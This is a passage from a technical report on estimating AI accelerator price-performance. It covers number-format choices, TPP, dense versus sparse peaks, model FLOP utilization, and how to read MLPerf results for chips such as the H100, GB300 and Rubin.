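One approach is to compare all chips in **one fixed format**, as Our World in Data does with FP32. This assumes that developers gain nothing from changing formats, and it fails when designers stop improving the chosen format, as the B300's INT8 speed shows. It also requires a substitute figure for chips that lack the format. For GPUs from before 2016, for example, Del Sozzo and colleagues use FP32 speeds in their FP16 series.

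Peak performance in **the best format in use at the time** comes closest to what developers get from their hardware. Using it assumes that a calculation in the new format is worth as much as one in the old format. It also requires the analyst to know when developers switched. The date a format first appears on a specification sheet is a poor guide to this, and training and inference may switch in different years. The series jumps at each switch.

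**Total Processing Performance (TPP).** The measure that Epoch AI uses, peak speed times the number of bits, comes from the US Commerce Department's export controls on AI chips. The rules take the dense peak, in trillions of operations per second, in whichever format gives the highest result. For the H100 and B300:

H100: 989 × 16 = 15,800

B300: 13,500 × 4 = 54,000

TPP treats an operation's value as proportional to its number of bits. An 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one, so a chip that doubles its operations per second by halving the number of bits has the same TPP. This prevents shorter formats from inflating a trend, but it also excludes any gains from developers learning to work with fewer bits.

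The choice of format still matters with TPP, because some chips score much higher in one format than in others. The B200 scores 36,000 in FP16, FP8 and FP4. The B300 scores 54,000 in FP4 but 36,000 in the other two, so its 50% advantage over the B200 applies only to models that run in FP4.

The same problem affects Epoch AI's price-performance series, which gives the GB300 a score of 2.33 and the GB200 a score of 1.76. The GB300's score is consistent with its FP4 peak, which Lockwood lists as 15,000 TFLOP/s, three times its FP8 peak. In FP8, its score would fall by a third to about 1.55, below the GB200's. At the rack prices used earlier, Google's TPU v7 would then have 1.5 to 2 times the GB300's performance per dollar, instead of at most a third more.

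The next table compares the methods on the H100 and Rubin. The last column uses SemiAnalysis's ownership costs, under which an hour of Rubin costs 3.1 times as much as an hour of the H100.

| Method | H100 | Rubin | Gain in peak | Gain per dollar of TCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 for both | 989 | 4,000 | 4.0-fold | 1.3-fold |
| FP8 for both | 1,979 | 17,500 | 8.8-fold | 2.9-fold |
| FP8 for the H100, FP4 for Rubin | 1,979 | 35,000 | 17.7-fold | 5.7-fold |
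| TPP | 15,800 | 140,000 | 8.8-fold | 2.9-fold |

A developer whose models need FP16 gets only about 30% more peak performance per dollar from Rubin, while one who can move from FP8 to FP4 gets nearly six times as much. For long-run trends, TPP is a reasonable default because it avoids both extremes, but an analyst should also report a fixed-format result to show how much the choice of format matters. A buyer should instead use the peak performance figure for the format their own models will run in.

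### Reading a specification sheet

Price-performance comparisons should use the dense tensor-core peak of one GPU package, in a number format that the models in question can use. The DGX B300 product page advertises 144 petaFLOPS, which is 18,000 TFLOP/s for each of the eight GPUs, but that figure is for sparse FP4. The dense FP4 peak is 13,500 TFLOP/s per GPU. A developer who runs models in FP8 should use the dense FP8 peak of 4,500 TFLOP/s, a quarter of the advertised per-GPU figure.

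If a sheet doesn't specify whether a figure is dense, the analyst can calculate the peak from the number of units, operations per cycle and clock speed, or look for a footnote in the full datasheet. The analyst can also compare peaks across formats. If peaks taken to be dense do not double as the number of bits halves, either the designer favored one format, as with the B300, or the analyst has mixed a sparse figure with a dense one.

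## Correcting peak performance for what training runs achieve

No training run reaches the peak performance of its chips. Most published figures for large language models fall between about 15% and 55% of the dense peak. Analysts correct for the shortfall with model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of the peak that goes into arithmetic the model needs in principle. Google researchers popularized the measure in 2022 with their language model PaLM.

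### Calculating MFU for a language model

MFU = operations per token × tokens per second / (chips × peak performance)

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies an input by each parameter and adds the product to a running total, which is two operations. The backward pass takes four operations per parameter, two to calculate how to change the parameter and two to carry the error back to the previous layer.

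Attention adds operations that depend on the length of the text. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) uses the formula

operations per token = 6 × parameters + 12 × layers × width × sequence length

where the width is the number of attention heads times the size of each. The parameter count excludes the input embedding, a lookup table that needs no arithmetic. For the model of about 8 billion parameters in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), with sequences of 8,192 tokens, attention makes up 22% of the total. For the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 it makes up only 8% at the same length.

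In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only those count. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained it at 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Each GPU therefore processed

272.8 × 10^9 / (86,400 × 2,048) = 1,542 tokens per second

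and performed

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 1,542 = 3.42 × 10^14 FLOP/s

That is 342 TFLOP/s, or 35% of the chip's 989 TFLOP/s peak in BF16, a 16-bit format that runs at the same speed as FP16. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give an impossible 628%.

DeepSeek's own figures include attention and are higher. DeepSeek reports an MFU of 43.7% (432 TFLOP/s) if every token attends to every other, and 38.9% (385 TFLOP/s) if each token attends only to earlier ones, as it does in practice. The difference of 47 TFLOP/s is half of the full attention count, so subtracting the other half from 385 leaves 338 TFLOP/s, close to the 342 calculated above. Counting only attention to earlier tokens measures useful work better, but many authors report the higher figure based on full attention.

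### Recomputed and miscounted operations

During the forward pass, the chip stores intermediate results that it will need for the backward pass. Developers short of memory can discard these results and recompute them later, which in the extreme case adds an extra forward pass and raises the count from six operations per parameter to eight. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU), unlike MFU, includes the repeated operations. Price-performance estimates should use MFU, because repeating an operation doesn't train the model any further.

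The gap between MFU and HFU depends on how much the developer recomputes. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) found that recomputing all activations made one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model 39% slower. Recomputing only the activations that take a lot of memory to store but little arithmetic to recompute, and dividing more of the stored activations among the chips, cut the slowdown to 4%. With both changes, a trillion-parameter model on 512 A100s had an MFU of 56.3% and an HFU of 57.0%.

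Authors sometimes confuse MFU with HFU. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, describe a video model that Nvidia trained on 256 GB200s with a reported MFU of 26%. They treat leaving out recomputed operations as an error and revise the figure to 33%. But by the usual definitions, 26% is the MFU and 33% is the HFU.

Counting errors can be larger for new model designs. Pedersen and colleagues found a mixture-of-experts job with a reported MFU of 54%, which made it look like one of the best in Nvidia's fleet. The training software had counted operations as if the experts processed larger inputs than they did, and the corrected MFU was 18%. The researchers noticed the error because counters on the chips, which record how often the tensor cores are active and at what clock speed, showed utilization of only 26%.

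### Where the lost performance goes

Chips fall short of their stated peak even on plain matrix multiplication. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites a maximum achievable speed of 794.5 TFLOP/s for an H100 multiplying matrices in BF16, which is 80% of the stated peak. The study's own training run on 128 H100s averaged 558 TFLOP/s, or 56% of the peak and 70% of the achievable speed. About 20 percentage points of the shortfall therefore come from the chip's limits on matrix multiplication, and 24 from everything else in the run.

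Much of the first part comes from clock speed dropping under heavy load. Nvidia calculates the H100's peak performance at 1,830 MHz, but Pedersen and colleagues recorded an average of 1,352 MHz during a sustained BF16 multiplication. That alone caps performance at 74% of the peak. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day because midday heat affected the clocks.

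Shorter number formats fall further below their peaks. On a GB200, FP4 should be eight times as fast as TF32, but Pedersen and colleagues measured a 6.1-fold speedup on large matrices. FP8 was 3.3 times as fast as TF32 instead of four, and BF16 was 1.8 times as fast instead of two. One cause is that short formats need extra scaling factors, which the chip has to load and apply.

**Memory traffic.** Some steps need little arithmetic for each number they fetch from memory, so the tensor cores sit idle until data arrives. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that standard measures of GPU utilization can stay high while this happens, even though MFU drops. Recommendation models are an extreme case because they consist mostly of large lookup tables. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) reports a measured MFU of 1.43% for one on Nvidia's A800. Using an MFU from language models would overstate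 the chip's useful speed on this model more than twentyfold.

**Communication.** Time that chips spend exchanging data is lost unless they can calculate at the same time. Meta's MFU fell from 41% to 38% when it lengthened Llama 3's training sequences from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens, a drop that Patel and Nishball attribute to the extra communication. Mixture-of-experts models add more communication, because each mixture-of-experts layer has to send every token to its experts, often on other chips, and collect the results. DeepSeek devoted up to 20 of each H800's streaming multiprocessors to communication, leaving fewer for arithmetic.

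**Pipeline idle time.** Developers often assign successive layers of a model to different groups of chips, which pass small batches of data along like an assembly line. The later groups wait at the start of each training step and the earlier ones at the end. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the ratio of idle to working time as

(groups − 1) / (sections per group × small batches)

With 16 groups, four sections of the model in each and 32 small batches, the ratio of idle time to computing time is 15/128, or 12%. Halving the number of small batches doubles it to 23%. This is one reason MFU tends to fall when a developer adds chips without increasing the total batch. DeepSeek's chips sat idle in this way for 2.06 seconds of each 19.9-second step, or about 10%.

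**Failures and restarts.** Developers usually measure MFU while a run is going normally, so a separate measure, "goodput", accounts for lost time. A run that loses 10% of its time to failures has a goodput of 90%. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports a goodput of 97% for Gemini 1.0 and 93% for Gemini 2.5, which Google trained on several groups of 8,960 TPUs. Early runs on GPUs could lose much more time. Meta lost 56% of the total time when it trained OPT-175B on 992 A100s, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024).

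Llama 3's training stopped 466 times in 54 days, or once every 2.8 hours, but was productive more than 90% of the time. Each stop therefore took up less than 17 minutes on average, compared with the hour assumed in the earlier ownership example. Multiplying Llama 3's 41% MFU by 90% gives about 37% of peak over the whole run. After this correction, subtracting the same lost hours when calculating TCO per hour of use would count them twice.

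### Reported values

The table divides each achieved speed by the dense peak of the format named in the row. Most of the Blackwell speeds come from NVIDIA's *Performance Summary*, with those for DeepSeek-V3 taken from the June 2026 edition.

| Chip | Model | Format | Chips | TFLOP/s per chip | MFU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1 trillion parameters | 16-bit | 512 | 176 | 56% | *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* |
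| H100 | Llama 3 405B | BF16 | 8,192 | 430 | 43% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| H100 | Llama 3 405B | BF16 | 16,384 | 400 | 41% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| H100 | Llama 3 405B | BF16 | 2,304 | 534 | 54% | Patel and Nishball |
| H100 | Llama 3 405B | FP8 | 1,024 | 784 | 40% | NVIDIA |
| GB200 | Llama 3 405B | FP8 | 256 | 2,063 | 41% | NVIDIA |
| GB200 | Llama 3 405B | FP4 | 256 | 2,734 | 27% | NVIDIA |
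| GB300 | Llama 3 405B | FP8 | 256 | 2,585 | 52% | NVIDIA |
| GB300 | Llama 3 405B | FP4 | 256 | 3,428 | 23% | NVIDIA |
| H800 | DeepSeek-V3 | FP8 | 2,048 | 385 | 19% | *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* |
| H100 | DeepSeek-V3 | FP8 | 1,024 | 338 | 17% | NVIDIA |
| GB200 | DeepSeek-V3 | FP8 | 256 | 1,280 | 26% | NVIDIA |
| GB300 | DeepSeek-V3 | FP8 | 256 | 1,640 | 33% | NVIDIA |

Nvidia's engineers tuned these benchmarks, and the 54% for the H100 comes from a cluster that Nvidia runs. Ordinary training jobs achieve lower utilization. Pedersen and colleagues found an average MFU of 25% across 608 jobs that one of Nvidia's research groups ran on H100s, and about 20% across several of its large clusters. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports 19% to 21% for small Turkish language models trained on H100s at a public supercomputing center. On the newer B300, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% of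 the BF16 peak in steady operation and 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included. For a well-run frontier project training a dense model in BF16, an analyst could reasonably assume 35% to 45%, but that range would be too high for chips in general.

Cluster size is a poor guide to MFU. In the 608 jobs, those on 64 GPUs averaged 24% MFU, those on 1,024 averaged 35% and those on 5,888 averaged 14%. These groups also trained different models, which probably matters more. In a controlled test on DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA kept 98.5% of the speed per GPU when it scaled from 256 to 1,024 GB300s.

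Recent public MFU figures are much scarcer for TPUs and AMD's chips, and goodput cannot replace them because it measures lost time, not speed. Software tuning also complicates comparisons. For example, *Chopper* (2025) studied training on eight of AMD's MI300X accelerators without advanced kernel fusion, which combines several steps to save memory traffic, so its results are not comparable with Nvidia's tuned benchmarks.

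An analyst without an MFU figure can calculate the one a chip would need to break even. At SemiAnalysis's ownership costs, a GB200 training Llama 3 405B in FP8 delivers 2,063 TFLOP/s for $1.86 an hour. A TPU v7 costs $1.03 and has a peak of 4,614, so it matches the GB200 per dollar at an MFU of

2,063 × (1.03 / 1.86) / 4,614 = 25%

By the same calculation, an MI300X with a peak of 1,300 TFLOP/s and a cost of $0.95 needs an MFU of 33% to match the price-performance of an H100 running at 54% in BF16.

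### How the denominator changes MFU

MFU can fall when training gets faster. In late 2025, Nvidia trained DeepSeek-V3 on GB300s at 3,848 tokens per second per GPU in BF16 and 4,357 in FP8. Training was 13% faster in FP8, but the GPU's peak is twice as high in FP8, so MFU fell from 38% to 22%. In another Nvidia test, on Nemotron 3 Super, the GB200 processed 7,040 tokens per second in both FP8 and FP4, but MFU was 12% in FP8 and 6% in FP4.

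Some authors avoid this by always dividing by the BF16 peak. DeepSeek did so, although it ran much of its model's arithmetic in FP8. It therefore reports 39% utilization where the table has 19%. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* does the same for FP4 training and points out that the result measures effective training speed, not how busy the FP4 units are. Such a figure can exceed 100%. For example, the GB300's 3,428 TFLOP/s on Llama 3 405B is 137% of its BF16 peak.

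Most real runs mix formats. Pedersen and colleagues handle this with an average peak:

effective peak = total operations / Σ (operations in each format / peak in that format)

If a GB200 performs half its operations in BF16 (peak 2,500 TFLOP/s) and half in FP8 (peak 5,000 TFLOP/s), its effective peak is 3,333 TFLOP/s. The simple average of 3,750 would be too high, because the chip spends more time on the slower half. On a 6,144-GPU run, Nvidia's researchers sometimes switched from mixed formats to BF16 alone for debugging. Speed stayed about the same while the effective peak fell, so MFU went up.

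Calculating model FLOP utilization (MFU) with a sparse peak halves the result, because the sparse peak is twice the dense one. NVIDIA's specifications for the GB200 rack list 360 petaFLOPS in BF16 for 72 GPUs, or 5,000 TFLOP/s each, but that figure assumes sparsity. Llama 3's MFU of 41% on the H100 would fall to about 20% if it were calculated using the sparse peak.

None of these choices affects price-performance if the analyst multiplies MFU by the same peak used to calculate it. Multiplying DeepSeek's 39% by the FP8 peak would give 770 TFLOP/s, twice the true speed. Comparing tokens per second is even safer when the model is the same, because it also avoids disagreements about how to count the operations in attention. DeepSeek processed 1,542 tokens per second per GPU, 19% more than the 1,297 in Nvidia's own benchmark, even though DeepSeek's chips had slower links.

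Training with a higher MFU can still cost more. The H100's MFU on Llama 3 405B in BF16 is 54%, twice the GB200's 27% in FP4, but the GB200 performs 5.1 times as many operations per second and costs only 1.6 times as much per hour. Each operation therefore costs 3.2 times as much on the H100. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 has a much lower MFU than Llama 3 405B, yet Patel and Nishball put DeepSeek-V3's final training run at about $5 million, compared with $29 million for Llama's pretraining on H100s.

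### What a changing MFU does to a trend

Achieved performance per dollar grows more slowly than peak performance per dollar if MFU falls:

1 / achieved doubling time = 1 / peak doubling time − log2(old MFU / new MFU) / years

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP16 peak performance per dollar grew 41% a year, which corresponds to a doubling time of 2.0 years. If MFU fell from 40% to 30% over a two-year chip generation, achieved performance per dollar would double every 3.5 years. If the same fall took ten years, the doubling time would be only 2.2 years. A change in MFU therefore matters most in comparisons between chip generations that are only a few years apart.

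The next table applies this to Llama 3 405B. It compares each chip with an H100 running in FP8 at 40% MFU, using NVIDIA's speeds and SemiAnalysis's hourly costs.

| Chip and format | MFU | Gain in peak per TCO dollar | Gain in achieved speed per TCO dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, FP8 | 41% | 1.6-fold | 1.7-fold |
| GB200, FP4 | 27% | 3.2-fold | 2.2-fold |
| GB300, FP8 | 52% | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
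| GB300, FP4 | 23% | 3.8-fold | 2.2-fold |

When both chips use FP8, MFU does not fall, and the GB200's gain in peak performance slightly understates its gain in achieved performance. MFU falls with the move to FP4. If the two chips are two years apart, moving from FP8 on the H100 to FP4 on the GB200 gives a doubling time of 1.2 years for peak performance per dollar and 1.8 years for achieved performance per dollar. Even the 1.8-year figure assumes that developers can train in FP4 without harming their models.

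The GB300's peak FP4 performance is 50% higher than the GB200's, but it trained only 25% faster in FP4. It was also 25% faster in FP8, where the two have the same peak, so the gain probably came from something other than the extra FP4 units. NVIDIA credits the GB300's larger memory and power budget for its advantage in training. Since the GB300 costs 24% more per hour, its achieved performance per dollar was about the same as the GB200's.

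Software improvements after a chip's release can distort these comparisons. Patel and Nishball found that the H100's MFU on GPT-3 in BF16 rose from 34% to 54% during 2024. An analyst who used the lower figure for the H100 and a figure from mature software for a chip released two years later would add 26% a year to the measured growth. Nvidia's claim of roughly three times the speed in one generation has this problem. Nvidia compared 1,648 TFLOP/s on the GB300 with an earlier 606 on the GB200, but the GB200 reaches 1,280 with software from June 2026, which reduces the gain to 1.3-fold.

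## Using MLPerf results as evidence of hardware progress

MFU figures for different chips often come from different models, teams and counting methods. MLPerf, a family of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, reduces this problem because all participants run the same AI tasks under shared rules. The results don't include prices, and the most publicized ones often depend more on the size of a cluster than on the speed of its chips, so analysts have to rework them before estimating price-performance.

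### What the two suites measure

MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, for example, MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* sets a target log perplexity of 5.6. Because training must reach this target, the MLPerf time reflects any extra training steps a model needs, which MFU does not. If a shorter number format makes each training step 30% faster but the model then needs 40% more steps, the chips process more tokens per second, yet the MLPerf time gets 8% longer.

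Most MLPerf training runs on large clusters last only minutes, because each benchmark covers a small part of a model's full training. Their times therefore leave out most of the failures and restarts that slow down real projects.

Training times also vary from run to run on identical hardware. Submitters repeat each benchmark a set number of times, discard the highest and lowest results and average the rest. MLCommons estimates that the averages still vary by about 2.5% in either direction for image benchmarks and 5% for the others. If two results are each off by up to 5%, a measured 1.5-fold gain could reflect a true gain of anywhere from 1.36-fold to 1.66-fold.

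MLPerf Inference measures how much work a finished model does per second while meeting an accuracy target. For DeepSeek-R1, the target is 99% of the accuracy that the model reaches in FP16. Data-center systems run up to three scenarios:

- In the offline scenario, the system has all the requests from the start and can process them in large batches.
- In the server scenario, requests arrive at random times, and the system has to respond within set limits, such as a maximum wait for the first token.
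- The interactive scenario has tighter limits, to represent uses such as AI agents.

NVIDIA's best results for DeepSeek-R1 in April 2026 were 2.49 million tokens per second offline, 1.56 million in the server scenario and 0.25 million in the interactive one. These totals may come from clusters of different sizes, so an analyst should look up each entry before comparing the results. A separate suite, MLPerf Endpoints, tests live services with different numbers of users.

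### Rules, review and submitters

Each suite has two divisions. The closed division requires every submitter to use the same model as the reference version, so that differences in speed come from the hardware and software. The open division allows a different model or a different training method.

MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* gives an example of why analysts should keep the two apart. The server maker HPE started from a training time of 475 minutes for Llama 3.1 405B on one GB300 rack. In the open division, it cut this to 50 minutes on the same hardware, a 9.5-fold gain, by shortening the warm-up phase and using smaller batches.

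MLCommons also labels each system by availability. Customers can already buy or rent "available" systems, while "preview" systems must qualify as available by the next round. A third label covers research and internal systems. A price-performance estimate should use available systems, because the others may have no market price.

Submitters provide their code, and the results go through peer review. MLCommons sometimes changes or invalidates a result after publication and keeps a log of these changes. The review does not cover what companies write about their results. MLCommons publishes a statement from each submitter without endorsing it. For example, ASUS's statement for Training v6.0 describes an "inference task" on Llama 2 7B, but the benchmark fine-tunes Llama 2 70B.

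Most submitters are chip designers, server makers and cloud companies. Of the 24 organizations in Training v6.0, Nvidia and 19 others submitted results on Nvidia chips. The other four (AMD, MiTAC, tinycorp and Vultr) describe systems with AMD chips.

### The 2026 rounds

MLCommons published four rounds of results in 2026:

| Round | Date | Submitters | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference v6.0 | April 1 | 24 | GPT-OSS-120B, a vision-language model, text-to-video, a new recommendation model, interactive DeepSeek-R1 |
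| Training v6.0 | June 16 | 24 | DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B, both mixture-of-experts models |
| Inference v6.1 | September 16 | 30 | Answering questions from a document collection; a coding agent on a small local machine |
| Training v6.1 | November 16 | At least 20 | Reinforcement learning on Qwen 3.5 397B; a new recommendation model |

Nvidia's pages leave it unclear which chips set the DeepSeek-V3 record in Training v6.0. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* lists a best time of 2.02 minutes and describes a run on 8,192 GPUs in GB200 systems, which suggests that this run set the record. Nvidia's technical post on the round attributes the 2.02 minutes to 8,192 GB300s. According to the submitters, there were two separate runs of that size. CoreWeave set the record on GB300s, and Nvidia used GB200s.

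The largest runs in Training v6.1 used 10,240 GPUs. Koparkar (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that Nvidia ran DeepSeek-V3 on that many GB300s, and that Microsoft Azure used the same number of GB200s. Nvidia's run was the fastest of the round on that model. Rubin, in its first training round, had the fastest time on the other six benchmarks.

### Calculating the gain per chip

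The best time on a benchmark can improve simply because someone used more chips. Multiplying the number of chips by the training time gives the total chip-minutes, which is closer to what a price-performance estimate needs:

gain per chip = (old chips × old minutes) / (new chips × new minutes)

The table applies this to the best times that NVIDIA reported after Training v5.1, in November 2025, and after v6.0, in June 2026.

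| Benchmark | Best time, v5.1 | Best time, v6.0 | Change in time | Change in chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 min on 5,120 GPUs | 7.07 min on 8,192 GPUs | −29% | +13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2 min on 512 GPUs | 4.46 min on 1,024 GPUs | −14% | +72% |
| FLUX.1 (image generation) | 12.5 min on 1,152 GPUs | 17.1 min on 512 GPUs | +37% | −39% |
| DLRM-DCNv2 (recommendation) | 0.71 min on 64 GPUs | 0.67 min on 64 GPUs | −6% | −6% |

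For the first three benchmarks, time and chip-minutes moved in opposite directions. The record time for Llama 3.1 405B fell by 29%, but the run used 13% more chip-minutes than the previous record. The 6% improvement on the recommendation model could be due to random variation.

Chip-minutes do not fully correct for cluster size, because larger clusters use their chips less efficiently. CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3 in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GB300s and in a record 2.02 minutes on 8,192. Four times as many chips made training only 2.7 times as fast, so the larger run used 46% more chip-minutes. At the ownership cost of $2.31 per GPU-hour used earlier, the smaller run cost $437 and the larger run cost $637.

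The loss can be larger for small models. On GPT-OSS-20B, the cloud company Lambda took 96.46 minutes with eight B200s, and CoreWeave took 26.98 minutes with 64 B200s. CoreWeave's run used 2.2 times as many chip-minutes.

The best evidence of hardware progress is a comparison of two chips in the same round, on the same benchmark and in clusters of similar size. In Training v6.1, 1,024 Rubin GPUs trained DeepSeek-V3 in 4.14 minutes and 1,024 GB300s took 8.03 minutes, so Rubin was 1.94 times as fast. Comparing Rubin's time with CoreWeave's June record on GB300s would make Rubin look half as fast as the GB300. Comparing the chip-minutes of those two runs would give a 3.9-fold gain, twice the true figure, because CoreWeave's cluster was much larger and ran older software.

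Chips of the same generation can differ in speed even when systems use the same number of them. In MLPerf Training v6.0, the benchmarking company KRAI tested Llama 2 70B fine-tuning on two Hopper systems, and it took 30% to 35% longer on GH200s than on H200s. KRAI attributes most of the difference to power, since the GH200s drew about 510 watts each and the H200s about 700. When comparing results, an analyst should match the exact system as well as the chip's name.

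### Chaining gains across rounds

Few MLPerf benchmarks last long enough to show a trend by themselves. MLPerf dropped GPT-3 from the training suite after v4.1 and had dropped its replacement, Llama 3.1 405B, by v6.1. Only three of the seven benchmarks in v5.1 remained a year later.

An analyst can get around this by multiplying gains from successive rounds, each measured between two chips on one benchmark. NVIDIA reported after Inference v5.1, in September 2025, that the GB300 produced 45% more tokens per GPU than the GB200 on DeepSeek-R1 in the offline scenario, and about five times as many as Hopper systems. A year later, Rubin was about 1.75 times as fast as the GB300 on the same model, a figure derived below. Chaining the results gives

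Rubin compared with the GB200: 1.45 × 1.75 = 2.5

Rubin compared with Hopper: 5 × 1.75 = 8.8

The method excludes software improvements made between the two rounds, because both chips in each comparison ran software from the same period, but it includes gains from shorter number formats. Nvidia used its version of FP4 extensively on the GB300, while Hopper's shortest floating-point format is FP8. The accuracy target limits how much quality a submitter can give up for speed by using shorter formats.

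At the ownership costs used earlier, an hour on Rubin costs 1.9 times as much as an hour on the GB200 and 3.0 times as much as one on the H200. Rubin's performance per dollar is therefore about 1.3 times that of the GB200 and three times that of Hopper.

When an analyst multiplies gains across several hardware generations, all the gains have to come from similar workloads. Nvidia advertises training gains of "up to 1.6x" from the GB200 to the GB300 and "up to 2x" from the GB300 to Rubin. Multiplying these gives 3.2x, but each is the highest figure from a set of benchmarks, so any single benchmark may not have improved by 3.2x. If MLPerf retires a benchmark partway through the chain, the analyst can switch to another, but has to assume that both would have shown similar gains.

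### Separating software from hardware

Comparisons across MLPerf rounds usually mix the effects of new chips and new software. AMD reports a 3.5-fold gain on Llama 2 70B fine-tuning between Training v5.0 and v6.0. The first result came from the MI300X using an 8-bit format and the second from the MI355X using a 4-bit format, after another year of software development. The figure fairly summarizes what AMD's customers gained, but it does not show how much of that came from the chip.

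Following one chip through several rounds isolates the effect of software:

total gain = software gain on the old chip × hardware gain in the new round

NVIDIA reports that its GB300 ran DeepSeek-R1 in the server scenario up to 2.7 times as fast in MLPerf Inference v6.0 as in v5.1, about six months earlier. If a new chip had been twice as fast as the GB300 in v6.0, comparing it with the GB300's v5.1 result would have shown a gain of up to 5.4 times, most of it from software.

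The 2.7-fold figure is an extreme case. Inference v5.1 was the GB300's first round, when its software had the most room to improve. The later result came from the cloud company Nebius, so a change of submitter may also have contributed. Gains also depend on the scenario. In the offline scenario, Nvidia's best GB300 total for DeepSeek-R1 rose only 8% between v6.0 and v6.1, from 2.49 million to 2.71 million tokens per second.

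Nvidia's account of its work for Training v6.0 suggests where software gains come from. On DeepSeek-V3, it lists an 8% gain from moving control of each training step onto the GPU and combining operations, 5% from faster routing of tokens to experts, 8% from overlapping communication with arithmetic and 4% from balancing work between groups of chips. These compound to 27%. In a separate test, the GB300's speed on the same model rose 27% in three months, from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s. On GPT-OSS-20B, moving control onto the GPU and combining operations gave a 93% gain without the other changes.

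Even within the same round, software can bias a comparison of two chips, because one chip's software may be more mature than the other's. Rubin's first results probably understate what it will achieve. NVIDIA (2026) reports that newer software has already shortened Rubin's training times on three of the seven benchmarks, although MLCommons has not verified those runs. A comparison can also favor the newer chip if engineers have stopped tuning software for the older one.

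Rule changes can look like progress too. In Inference v6.1, MLCommons began allowing speculative decoding in two interactive tests, as Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) explains. With this technique, a system predicts several tokens ahead and checks them in one pass through the model. An analyst following a chip's results on those two tests should start a new series at v6.1.

### Adding the price: Rubin against the GB300

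To measure price-performance, MLPerf results have to be divided by a cost from another source. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of ownership at $3.61 an hour for Rubin and $2.31 for the GB300, so Rubin has to be 1.56 times as fast to match the GB300's performance per dollar.

Press coverage of Inference v6.1 suggests that it clears this bar easily. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a system with 72 Rubin GPUs (the VR200) was 95% faster than the GB300. At these costs, that would be a gain of 25% per dollar:

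1.95 / (3.61 / 2.31) = 1.25

But the article does not specify the scenario, and Nvidia's listed results for DeepSeek-R1 give a smaller advantage. NVIDIA lists 1,183,327 tokens per second for 72 VR200s and 2,705,130 for 288 GB300s:

VR200: 1,183,327 / 72 = 16,435 tokens per second per GPU

GB300: 2,705,130 / 288 = 9,393 tokens per second per GPU

Rubin is therefore 1.75 times as fast as the GB300, and its advantage per dollar is 12%, about half of what the press figure implies. The difference in cluster size hardly matters, because Nvidia reports that its 288 GB300s ran at 99% of the per-GPU speed of a single rack. Both results are probably from the offline scenario. If the GB300 result were from the server scenario, it would be 74% above Nvidia's best server result in v6.0, but the largest software gain Nvidia reports between the two rounds is 60%. The press figure of 95% may be for another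 scenario.

Nvidia also advertises "up to 3.7x" the GB300's throughput for Rubin in the same round. The next table shows how Rubin's estimated price-performance depends on which result is used. The training figures come from Training v6.1, where both chips ran each benchmark in clusters of the same size.

| Test | Rubin's speed per GPU (GB300 = 1) | Rubin's performance per dollar (GB300 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
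| Inference, Nvidia's highest figure | 3.7 | 2.37 |
| Inference, press figure | 1.95 | 1.25 |
| Inference, DeepSeek-R1 from listed results | 1.75 | 1.12 |
| Training, DeepSeek-V3 | 1.94 | 1.24 |
| Training, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 1.02 |
| Training, Llama 2 70B fine-tuning and FLUX.1 | 1.5 | 0.96 |
| Training, Qwen 3.5 397B and DLRMv4 | 1.4 | 0.90 |

The geometric mean of Rubin's speed on the seven training benchmarks is 1.55 times the GB300's, just below the 1.56 it needs to break even. On these results, a company that trains a range of models would get about the same amount of training per dollar from either chip. One that trains large mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek-V3 would get about a quarter more from Rubin.

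The improvement looks much larger on specification sheets. Rubin has 2.3 times the GB300's dense FP4 peak and 3.5 times its dense FP8 peak, which would give it 1.5 to 2.2 times the performance per dollar. Some of the shortfall in measured performance may disappear as Rubin's software improves. The rest would be a fall in MFU between generations, which a trend based on peak performance would miss.

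### Missing chips and tuned systems

Companies choose which benchmarks to enter, so MLPerf is a poor basis for ranking all the chips on the market. taekim reports in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* that Google entered its TPU v6e in Inference v5.0 but no TPU in v5.1 or v6.0. The current TPU v7, which looks strong in several of the earlier calculations, therefore has no result in either round. Google's Training v6.0 entry ran on Nvidia's GPUs, and Koparkar lists Google Cloud among those who used Nvidia's hardware in v6.1. Amazon and the specialized AI chip makers Cerebras and Groq did not submit to Inference v6.0 or Training v6.0.

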